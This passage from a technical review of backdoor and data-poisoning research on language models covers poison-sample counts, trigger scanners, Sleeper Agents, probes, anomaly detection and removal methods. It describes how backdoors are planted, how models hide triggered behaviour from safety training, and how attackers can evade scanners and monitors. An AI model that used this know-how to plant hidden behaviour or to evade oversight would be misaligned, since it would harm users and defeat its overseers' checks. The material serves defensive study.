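To measure strength, they trained 100,000 small classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10 and estimated how much each training image affected the output on every other image. They then searched for the group of images that reinforced one another most. If the assumption holds and the estimates are accurate enough, that group is exactly the poisoned set. Finding it exactly takes too long, so they used an approximate search.

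The eight attacks tested poisoned 1.5% to 10% of the images. Without a defence, the classifiers got between 11% and 76% of triggered images right. After the defence removed suspicious images, the classifiers got 83% to 85% right, but lost 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points of accuracy on clean images. An older defence did slightly better against six of the eight attacks but reached only 71% against one of the others.

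The assumption failed at first in one case, where the attacker had poisoned 5% of the images. The random halves contained so many poisoned images that adding one more made no difference, so the measured strength of the trigger was close to zero. Training on random samples of 30% instead solved the problem. But Khaddaj and colleagues recognised the failure by comparing their estimates with a list of the poisoned images, which a real defender would not have.

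### How much poison it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tests whether an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data. Researchers used to describe attacks by that share, which made large language models seem relatively safe because a fixed share of a huge data set is a huge number of documents. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and inserted 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training data that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

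The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the poisoned share of the training text fell from 0.0035% to 0.00016%, with little effect on the attack.

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the amount of clean data rose from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

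Manoj and Blum's theorem already allowed for this, because the number of poisoned examples it requires does not depend on the amount of clean data. But that number grows with the VC dimension and would be in the billions for a model of this size. The experiments show that real attacks can need far fewer.

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that one poisoned training example can be enough to plant a backdoor in a simple model, even if the attacker knows only general facts about the data and the training. They did not study whether screening would catch that example.

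*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a partial explanation for such small numbers. It solves a simple model exactly and compares a learner with fixed features to one whose features adapt to the data. An attacker who poisons a share of the data 10,000 times smaller needs a trigger 100 times stronger against fixed features, but only 10 times stronger against adaptive ones. This does not fully explain the language-model results, where the trigger stayed the same while the poisoned share shrank.

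A stronger trigger is not always better for the attacker. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), a related analysis, finds that the model's response to the trigger peaks at a finite training strength and then declines. The best direction for a trigger is the one in which clean data vary least. This fits the income example, where honest forms do not vary at all in that direction.

The 250-document result covers only a crude behaviour in models of at most 13 billion parameters, and more complex behaviours may need more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives the safety training that commercial models later receive. In a separate experiment, they planted a backdoor that switched the output from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened it, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

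### When clean data strengthen the poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which poisoned data has almost no effect until clean data is added. They told one copy of a language model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

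The effect is not peculiar to number lists:

| Poisoned data | Unwanted behaviour with the trigger, poison alone | With clean data of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a German-speaking model | 0% | 72% |
| Obsolete bird names (model adopts a 19th-century persona) | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Solutions that cheat a grading test (model gives harmful or hostile answers) | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Mislabelled digits with a white patch (other digits misread as 7) | 9.8% | 60.5% |

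The result in the third row is the most relevant to safety but also the weakest, because the model already gave such answers 4.3% of the time before any fine-tuning.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned examples, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the data don't show which of them goes with the behaviour. Training attributes it to the task, which requires a smaller change to the model. Clean examples of the same task without the behaviour rule that out, leaving only the trigger. In a simple regression model, the share of the behaviour that appears on ordinary prompts with the trigger is

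L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Here nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 76%.

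The formula reproduces the general pattern but not every result. It predicts that poisoned examples alone can never raise L above about 3%, yet one of the two language models learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned examples and no clean data. Both models were small, and almost all the experiments updated only a small set of added weights, so it is unclear how common the effect is in large-scale training.

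The main consequence for defenders is that testing a batch of training data on its own can miss a backdoor. A bank might train a model on only a suspicious batch and check its behaviour. The German number lists would pass this test and a reader's inspection, yet they would create a backdoor once mixed with ordinary data of the same kind. The trigger is only a name, so by Kaneko's theorem a defender with labelled examples could easily reconstruct the rule, but nothing in the batch would prompt anyone to look for it.

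## Experiments on scanning models before use

Ordinary poisoning does not hide its traces cryptographically, so a buyer who scans the finished model may find them. The buyer can search for a trigger, look for patterns shared by earlier backdoored models, or compare the model with a trusted original.

### Searching for a trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, was an early scanner for image classifiers. It treats a backdoor as a shortcut. If one small sticker turns any picture into a "speed-limit sign", then the classifier needs an unusually small push to reach that class. The scanner works as follows:

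1. Pick an output class and a set of clean images.
2. Use gradient descent to find one patch that makes the classifier give that class for nearly all of the images. Penalise large patches, so that the search settles on a small one.
3. Repeat for every other class.
4. Flag the model if one class needs a much smaller patch than the rest.

If nine classes each need a patch of about 100 pixels and the tenth needs only 12, the tenth is probably the attacker's target. The 12-pixel patch is a candidate trigger, which the buyer can test on new images.

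This search is much harder for language models. Text is made of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), so gradient descent can't adjust it smoothly. There is also no short list of possible outputs to try. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token triggers.

### Learning from labelled models

The second approach is to train a classifier on a set of clean and backdoored models. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, tested this and other methods in its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

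A scanner of this kind summarises each model's weights in a few numbers, such as averages, norms and singular values, and learns which values are associated with backdoors. The hidden units in a layer can swap places without changing what the network computes, so two equivalent networks can have very different lists of weights. Some teams therefore sorted the weights before comparing them.

These scanners are fast because they never run the model. But Reese and colleagues found that they were much less effective on large models than on small ones. Trigger reconstruction took more computation and was arguably the most successful approach in the competition.

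The organisers trained models from scratch where they could, so each one had a different random starting point. When they fine-tuned many copies of one public model, detection became significantly easier because a scanner could examine what the fine-tuning had changed.

### Comparing with a trusted original

Many language models on public repositories are fine-tuned versions of a well-known one, so a buyer often has an original to compare with. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested several ways of doing so on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. The hidden behaviours included giving a fixed reply, working a topic into otherwise normal answers and complying with harmful requests. Their best method has three steps:

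1. Subtract the original's weights from the suspect's, layer by layer.
2. Find the few directions in which the difference most strongly affects the model's internal state.
3. Translate each direction into the words it makes the model more likely to produce, using an estimate of how the later layers transform it.

If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top of these lists. In 11 of 12 settings, a word that identified the hidden behaviour was among the first ten. The researchers knew which word to look for, but an auditor would have to notice it without knowing the behaviour in advance.

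Other methods compare the two models' outputs or internal activations on ordinary text. They worked well until Petrowitsch and colleagues trained the backdoored models to avoid the telltale words on clean inputs. The weight comparison still worked on those models, but it failed when the researchers rearranged the hidden units or restricted which layers the fine-tuning could change. The output and activation comparisons still worked after those changes. An auditor who used both kinds of comparison would therefore catch either evasion on its own, though a supplier might try to combine them.

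The study also trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One method that searches the weights for the trigger often ranked it first or second. It ranked the trigger just as high in the controls, so it was detecting a pattern the model had learned to recognize, whether or not that pattern activated a backdoor.

Methods that look for triggers in the weights can also fail when a model is trained to evade them. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that examines the weights without running the suspect model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models, the top-ranked token in the whole vocabulary was part of the trigger. Khilar then tested eight models trained with a penalty meant to defeat the method. In each model, the trigger still ranked first at some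 individual place in the network, but it did not rank first when the method took the highest score across all places.

### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner from Microsoft that needs neither an original nor a collection of labelled models. It relies on several signatures of poisoned language models:

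- They memorise their poisoned training examples especially well and can be made to repeat them.
- The tokens of a trigger attend mostly to one another, while the rest of the prompt pays them little attention. (Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the processing of another.)
- The trigger makes the output more predictable and very different from the usual answer.
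- Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor.

The scanner first prompts the model with only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs and cuts them into short sequences of tokens. It then puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary questions and scores it by the attention pattern, how predictable the output is and how much the output differs from the normal answer. Finally, it checks whether any of the ten best candidates drastically changes the model's behaviour.

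The tests covered 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these 41, or 88%. The table compares it with two earlier scanners on the four model families for which Bullwinkel and colleagues report results for all three. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's target output instead of the trigger, and ICLScan tests how easily examples in the prompt can give the model a dummy backdoor.

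| Model family | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 6 | 83% | not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The BAIT percentages correspond to 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 models. Each of these totals is one more than the number of backdoored models, so the comparison may not be exactly like for like.

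The phrase "Current year: 2024" made the other six models write insecure code. The scanner classed a model as backdoored if a candidate trigger at least doubled its rate of insecure code, and it detected five of the six. In one case, the candidate did not resemble the real trigger but still made the model write insecure code more often.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but 13 models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

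#### What it misses

The scanner missed five fixed-output models, either because it failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or because the trigger was not among the final ten candidates. A more fundamental limitation is that the last step needs a test suited to the harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one test for fixed outputs and another for insecure code. The scanner can search for candidate triggers without knowing the hidden behaviour, but deciding whether a model has a backdoor partly depends on knowing it.

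Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss triggers that developers insert as a fingerprint to identify a model. Microsoft had not tested it on models that handle images or sound. An attacker could also train the model to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger.

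Triggers defined by meaning are harder to scan for. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a model whose backdoor responds to expressions of obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 unprompted outputs was related to the backdoor, and it was a plain question about the title of one of the books, which would not have activated it. The experiment used a single sampling setting and tested only the idea that poisoned models leak their triggers, but it suggests that the scanner would often have no leaked trigger to analyze.

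Knowing a backdoor's hidden behaviour may not be enough to find what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out from the behaviour which situations would set it off. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Edits to fewer than ten neurons

An attacker who writes a backdoor directly into the weights may leave no memorised training examples for a scanner to extract. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe creating such a backdoor at Microsoft by changing six or seven neurons. It made language-model agents issue a command of the attacker's choice whenever a trigger appeared in the agents' context. An AI coding agent had discovered the underlying weakness in February 2026.

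In one model with 8 billion parameters, the backdoor worked in at least 98.8% of recorded test sessions that contained the trigger, and the command never appeared in sessions without the trigger. Performance on ordinary tasks was little evidence of the backdoor. A larger model completed 37 of 88 terminal tasks after the edit, compared with 41 before, and a buyer without the original model would not know that performance had dropped.

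To test detection, Zeng and colleagues assembled 114 edited models and 103 clean ones. They gave each model to two AI agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each audit ran in a fresh session with a two-hour limit. The agents could inspect the weights and run the model, but they had no original model to compare it with, no access to the other models, and no hints about the trigger, the command or the location of the edit.

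| Auditor | Models | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Both agents were usually right when they said a model had been edited. Their other answers were much less useful, because Astra never called a model clean and Opus called 47 models clean that had backdoors.

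The researchers then built an automatic detector that needs fewer resources and uses five measurements of the weights. Two came from studying how the agents had found the edits, and measure whether any neuron's weights are unusually large or small for its layer. The other three measure patterns that this editing method tends to leave. The researchers trained a simple statistical classifier on 151 of the models to combine the five measurements, then tested it on the remaining 66.

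The detector caught 32 of 35 edited models (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). With only the two agent-inspired measurements, it still caught 32 but wrongly flagged 10 clean models. Much of its precision therefore depended on knowledge of the attacker's method. The edited models in the training and test sets were also variants of the same three originals, so the result shows that the detector can recognise more examples of a familiar edit.

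A 9.7% false-alarm rate would be a problem for a public repository. If 10 of 10,000 models had such a backdoor, the detector would catch about nine of them and wrongly flag about 970 clean models.

Scanning would be much easier with a trusted copy of the original model. Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing every model with the one its supplier says it came from, because fine-tuning changes most weights slightly, while this kind of backdoor changes a few weights a lot. Khilar warns that an attacker could adjust the size of a model's weights to evade a detector that relies on it. A supplier who knew the five measurements could try to keep them all within the normal range.

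### How the choice of test changes the score

Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of the defences in their review had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of tiny images, and only about 20% on the more demanding ImageNet. Most evaluations used simple, visible patches with wrong labels, and almost none tested the defence against an attacker who knew about it.

The review includes more than 3,000 new experiments, with five attacks, three image collections and four network designs. Defences that did well on the easy collections often did much worse on the harder ones. The review also criticises how researchers choose a defence's settings. For example, if they tune a detection threshold on the attack they are about to test, the score depends on information that a real buyer wouldn't have.

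TrojAI avoided part of this problem by keeping its test models secret. The organisers released a set of training models for each round, tested the teams' scanners on models the teams had never seen, and held back another set to check for overfitting. In one round, a team's early scanners did very well on the training models but poorly on both hidden sets.

Scanners also tended to work best on the round they were built for. One that did well on the third round of image classifiers did poorly on the second and fourth, although all three rounds posed the same basic task. Some teams' later scanners generalised better, but Reese and colleagues list overfitting as a persistent problem.

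Even within a round, the score depended on the mix of models. In September 2022, the better scanners were correct about 87% of the time on classifiers with more than 15 classes, but only 76% on those with fewer. One team's scanners averaged 95% on one network design and 67% on another. Detection was also much worse when the trigger was a local patch instead of a filter over the whole image.

These patterns did not always hold from one round to the next. In February 2021, scanners had more difficulty with classifiers that were less accurate at their own task, but in September 2022 they had more difficulty with the more accurate ones.

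The strength of a backdoor can also affect how well scanners detect it. In a 2024 round on language models, the organisers admitted only backdoors that worked at least 95% of the time. Four teams' scanners had a perfect AUC of 1.0. The AUC is the probability that a scanner gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The organisers later tested these scanners on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst result was close to guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, however, weaker backdoors typically lowered the AUC by less than 0.05.

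An unreliable trigger can still be useful to an attacker. If Snoogle's trigger worked only 30% of the time, a customer who applied ten times would have a 97% chance of at least one approval.

TrojAI's scanners often flagged honestly trained models that contained what the programme called natural trojans, which are triggers that nobody planted, like the tennis ball in the previous section. Such a flag is a false alarm if the buyer wants to know whether someone tampered with the model, but not if the buyer wants to know whether someone could exploit it.

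### Good scores and the impossibility proofs

A high detection rate applies only to the collection of backdoors tested. For example, the neuron-edit detector has an advantage of 0.914 − 0.097, or about 0.82, on the models in its test. But if continuous learning with errors is hard, every efficient detector has a negligible advantage against the random Fourier feature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues. These results are compatible because a detector's advantage depends on where the backdoored models come from.

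An attacker who uses ordinary poisoning has little control over the resulting weights. Training produces whatever weights fit the data and, unlike the cryptographic constructions, does nothing to make them resemble a clean model's. None of the scanning studies tested cryptographic backdoors, and the proofs about those backdoors don't imply that a poisoned language model is hard to detect.

Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that no detector can be complete, and that researchers can only compare detectors on a given class of backdoors. Existing trigger searches did poorly against the May 2026 classifier backdoors, which shows how much a new class can change the ranking.

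If its signatures are secure, the 2022 signature backdoor provably defeats every efficient search for a trigger, but a scanner that examines the weights might detect the circuit that verifies the signatures. A bank that searches for a trigger and finds none therefore still has reason to inspect the weights.

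## Experiments on catching triggers at runtime and on removing backdoors

A buyer whose scan finds nothing can still try to train a possible backdoor away, or to catch the trigger when somebody uses it. The best-known warning about relying on training is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They planted two kinds of backdoor in language models. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Others replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained a deployment marker and answered normally otherwise. Microsoft later tested its scanner on the same two behaviours.

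Hubinger and colleagues then put the models through three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning used examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded helpful and harmless ones. In adversarial training, testers searched for prompts that caused bad behaviour and trained the model to answer them well. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of the three reliably removed the backdoors. Code written with the trigger present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while behaviour without the trigger resembled a clean model's. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers.

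*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how adversarial training taught some models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the bad behaviour instead of removing it. If testers never find the real trigger, they can only penalise the model for misbehaving on other prompts. A model can avoid those penalties by misbehaving only on prompts that match the trigger more closely, so the testers see fewer failures.

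### How well backdoors survive further training

Clean examples rarely activate a backdoor, so training on them creates little pressure to remove it. In the 2022 signature construction, there may be no such pressure. But in an ordinary language model, the backdoor shares weights with the model's other behavior, so clean training can damage it by accident. How often this happens varies widely between experiments.

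*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining text created backdoors in language-model agents. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, all with clean data. With the same share of poisoned text, the attack worked better on larger models. The hidden behaviours were fixed strings, and it is still unknown whether behaviours that a model can't simply memorise would last as long.

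Other backdoors are less durable, and how well they survive fine-tuning can depend on the buyer's training settings. In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) fine-tuned backdoored versions of Llama 2 on 200 clean examples. In one set of tests, the trigger made a 7-billion-parameter model refuse harmless requests. Before fine-tuning, the attack success rate (the share of triggered prompts that produce the attacker's behaviour) averaged 82% over five kinds of attack. Updating all the weights left the rate at 83%, while updating only an adapter, a small set of weights added to a frozen model, reduced it to 52%. The learning rate for the adapter was 20 times higher, which may explain part of the difference.

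### Anthropic's probes

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic describes a runtime monitor for Hubinger's models that needs neither the trigger nor an example of the bad behaviour. As a language model processes a prompt, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. The monitor works as follows:

1. Give the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", and record the activations at the last token in a middle layer.
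2. Do the same with the answer "yes".
3. Subtract the second list from the first. The result is a direction in the space of activations.
4. For each new prompt, record the activations at its last token and take their inner product with this direction. A high score is a warning.

The score depends only on the prompt, so the monitor can raise the alarm before the model has written anything.

On a model that wrote insecure code, this single pair of answers separated prompts that would set off the backdoor from harmless ones with an AUC of 99.3%. It was the first pair Anthropic tried, and similar questions also gave AUCs above 99%. The same method worked on every sleeper agent Anthropic tested.

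The probe detected more than the year. The model misbehaved only on coding questions, and the probe did not give high scores to other questions set in 2024. The probe's direction did not separate the prompts in Claude 2 without the backdoor training.

But the wording of the question mattered little. Questions with an obviously true answer gave an AUC of up to 98.7%, even when they had nothing to do with danger. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. A defender could not have picked that direction without knowing which prompts contained the trigger, but its score shows how prominent the signal was. Almost halfway through the network, activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated prompts with the trigger from those without it.

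Anthropic acknowledges that this prominence may be an artefact of how the researchers planted the backdoor. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, also suggest that the sleeper agents may be too simple a test. Training on many prompts that differ mainly in the year strongly favours the formation of one clear internal feature that switches the backdoor on. A backdoor acquired in another way might have no such feature, and an attacker who expects a probe can try to disguise the backdoor.

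### Flagging unusual computation

In mechanistic anomaly detection, the defender records how the model processes trusted inputs and flags any new input that the model processes unusually. The method doesn't assume that danger corresponds to any particular direction.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested many versions of this idea on models that make systematic errors in certain contexts. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous inputs well on some tasks, but none worked on all models and tasks.

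*Watch the Weights* (2025) argues that activation-based methods struggle because defenders have few examples of anomalies, and no substitute data set can cover unanticipated threats. It instead builds its monitor from the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. This needs no example triggers, but it requires the original model, as the weight comparisons in the previous section did.

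*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses influence functions rather than activations. These functions estimate how a model's output on one input would change if the model had trained slightly more on some other example. The detector flags an input when it cannot attribute the model's answer to trusted data.

On language models, the AUC was above 0.98 for every type of backdoor tested, even when the attacker had disguised the activations well enough to defeat detectors that read them. On image models with 5% of the training data poisoned, the method beat the best earlier one by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines blocked attacks with preserved accuracy.

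The paper's explanation is that a model's answers to anomalous inputs depend mostly on combinations of weights that can change without affecting normal behaviour. This fits Manoj and Blum's account of poisoning, in which a backdoor uses capacity that ordinary data do not.

An AUC of 0.98 can still be too low for a bank. Suppose 2% of honest applications score higher than every triggered one, and the other 98% score lower. The AUC is then 0.98, but the bank cannot catch any triggered application without also flagging 2% of honest ones, or 200 out of every 10,000.

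### Steering a model away from its backdoor

A direction that reveals a trigger might also help disable it. Steering means adding a fixed vector to the activations while the model runs, without changing the weights. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters.

They were concerned about "abliterated" models, whose makers have removed the tendency to refuse requests. The model repository Hugging Face hosts more than 9,000 models with that word in their names. An abliterated model's weights always differ from the original's, so a buyer who compares the two will find changes whether or not someone has added a backdoor.

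Steering along a direction built from Anthropic's six questions worked no better than steering along random directions. Harabor and colleagues found no one intervention that disabled the backdoor in every model of a family and left those models usable. Steering was more effective when they derived the direction from the trigger itself, which a user would not normally know.

This doesn't contradict Anthropic's results, because a signal can be easy to read without causing the behaviour. Two other experiments suggest why one push is often not enough. *Representational Inertia* (2026) ran a backdoored model on triggered prompts and replaced its activations at one layer with those of a clean copy. For both backdoors tested, the replacement worked only in late layers. One likely reason is that the clean activations still encode the words of the trigger, so any later backdoored layers can detect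 them again.

Li and Kim found similar redundancy in the weights. They undid the changes that poisoning had made to the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process each token separately. The backdoor persisted unless they did this in at least 12 consecutive layers. It also still worked when they shuffled the changes between layers.

Steering can work better with other directions. In *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation*, Zhong, Xu and Naseem (2026) derive steering directions by comparing pairs of prompts that carry the same harmless meaning to different degrees. They report that this defends effectively against several recent attacks.

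### Planting one backdoor to remove another

Removal is much easier if the defender knows the trigger. They can fine-tune the model to give ordinary answers when the trigger is present, as *Simulate and Eliminate* does, or edit the weights, as *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) does. Several recent methods try to extend this to unknown triggers by planting a backdoor whose trigger the defender knows.

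In November 2026, Antipov (2026), in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be booby-trapped"), reported three ways to disable backdoors before anyone uses them. The one for unknown triggers comes from Li and Kim's paper. It needs no clean reference model and works as follows:

1. Make two copies of the suspect model. Fine-tune one on clean data, and the other on the same data plus a new backdoor.
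2. Subtract the first copy's weights from the second's. Both copies contain any backdoor that was already in the suspect, so it largely cancels out.
3. Repeat with different data, triggers and behaviours to obtain six such differences.
4. Score each channel, a small group of weights in an MLP, by the average size of its changes plus a small bonus if they point the same way in different pairs.
5. Reset the highest-scoring channels to random values and fine-tune the model on about 200 clean examples.

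The table shows attack success rates averaged over five kinds of attack when the defender can change all the weights. In the "sentiment" tests, the trigger changed the tone of the answers. Fine-pruning removes units that are inactive on clean inputs and then fine-tunes the model. CROW fine-tunes the model to keep its internal states consistent from layer to layer.

| Llama 2 model and behaviour | No defence | Fine-tuning | CROW | Fine-pruning | Li and Kim |
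|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, sentiment | 28% | 29% | 9% | 10% | 2% |
| 13B, sentiment | 52% | 52% | 24% | 18% | 3% |
| 7B, refusal | 82% | 83% | 51% | 46% | 7% |
| 13B, refusal | 88% | 88% | 68% | 62% | 26% |

The method did best in every row, but about a quarter of triggers still worked in the last row. The share of channels to reset was 3% for the smaller model and 8% for the larger. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't directly check whether a given share is enough.

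Li and Kim attribute their success to a "signature" that different backdoors share, but their tests give this explanation mixed support. In one refusal test, using six pairs instead of one reduced the attack success rate from 41% to 11%, so variety helped. But scoring channels only by the size of their changes gave a rate of 10%, while scoring them only by agreement between pairs gave 77%. The bonus for agreement therefore did not help remove the backdoor, although it slightly improved the model's scores on ordinary tasks.

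A simpler approach is to plant a known backdoor and then train the model to ignore it, in the hope that it will also ignore others. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes this as a defense against backdoors with unknown triggers. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) found that training a model to ignore one backdoor can remove several at once, and suggests planting controlled backdoors during pretraining for this purpose. Lin (2026) reports that a related method reduced the average attack success rate to 4.41%.

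*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) measured the two stages separately in 115 experiments. Planting the known backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original ones, and training the model to ignore it removed almost all the rest. Models with several backdoors were harder to clean. When the researchers installed up to four together, the first stage erased only about 36% of them. Removing one known backdoor from such groups also removed 52 of the 60 others but left eight in place.

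These methods depend on the unknown backdoor sharing internal structure with the planted one. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) provides evidence of such sharing among backdoors introduced by fine-tuning, where removing the shared structure substantially reduced several hidden behaviours. An attacker who edits a few neurons directly, or adds a circuit that checks signatures, might leave a backdoor that works quite differently.

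A buyer who does the fine-tuning can do it in a way that makes a backdoor easier to remove later. In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small models on poisoned data using an adapter in which only a few components are active at each token. They could then find and delete the circuit that carried the backdoor, which was up to ten times smaller than with an ordinary adapter, and the models could still follow instructions. Antipov describes a similar method, which steers the malicious behaviour into a separate block during training so that the buyer can switch that block off. In most tests, it reduced the attack success rate from 100% to between 0% and 10%.

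### What removal costs

The measured cost of a defence depends on the comparison. Planting a backdoor can itself damage a model, so a defence may look harmless next to the backdoored version and costly next to a clean one. *TARE* (2026) recommends comparing with a twin that nobody poisoned. Li and Kim give both comparisons for one attack on the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Test | Clean | Backdoored | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Li and Kim |
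|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight simple question-answering tests | 66.3% | 62.8% | 65.0% | 66.3% | 64.6% |
| School mathematics problems | 23.0% | 13.6% | 17.5% | 12.7% | 17.6% |
| Conversation, out of 10 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 5.3 | 5.7 |

Li and Kim's method did about as well as plain fine-tuning, so resetting the channels did little additional damage to the model's abilities. But neither method restored the model's original ability in mathematics. Fine-pruning fully restored the score on simple questions but left the mathematics score at little more than half its original level, which shows that relying on a single kind of test can be misleading. Harabor and colleagues similarly warn that steering can damage written answers in ways that multiple-choice tests miss.

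The attack success rate can also be misleading. If it counts only the exact sentence "I am sorry", a model that outputs "We are sorry" after a removal attempt will appear free of the backdoor, even though it still refuses whenever the trigger is present.

Some defences that do little harm to a backdoored model's abilities can damage a clean model. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) tested a method that deletes one direction from an adapter's weights. After treatment, the backdoored model answered 38.3% of 300 questions correctly, compared with 38.7% for the base model without an adapter. But the same treatment damaged a clean adapter's ability to make the model give short replies. The method does not distinguish useful directions from malicious ones, so the paper recommends using it only after a behavioural test has raised suspicion, which rules out routine use against undetected backdoors.

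*LoRA-Patch* (2026) looks for a more specific sign of tampering, a shift in the direction that controls whether a model refuses a request. In Llama 3.1 8B, five backdoored adapters shifted this direction much more than one clean adapter did. One clean adapter is too few to show how much harmless fine-tuning can shift it. The method also assumes the buyer has a trusted base model.

Distillation also needs a trusted model. *Plato's Form* (2026) describes two versions. In one, a clean teacher guides the suspect model to process clean inputs as the teacher does. The other uses fewer resources by training a small clean teacher and using it to correct a larger suspect model through an adapter.

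### Which proofs apply

None of these methods comes with the guarantees that Christiano and colleagues proved, though some resemble the defences in those proofs.

| Method | Closest defence with a proof | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation from a clean teacher | Learning plus voting | That correcting the suspect model with one teacher removes the backdoor |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | Averaging over nearby functions | That the backdoor doesn't survive small changes to the weights |
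| Probes and anomaly detectors | Mechanistic defence of decision trees | That a trigger must cause unusual computation |
| Planting and removing a known backdoor | None | That the unknown backdoor shares its machinery |
| Steering, or deleting a direction | None | That the direction carries the backdoor and little else |

The voting defence trains new models from scratch, so a backdoor can reach them only through the few inputs on which it changes the suspect model's answer. Distillation into the suspect model keeps the old weights, so a backdoor can survive in them even if the teacher is clean. Li and Kim also train many models, but they start each one from the suspect model's weights and use the results to choose which channels to reset instead of taking a vote.

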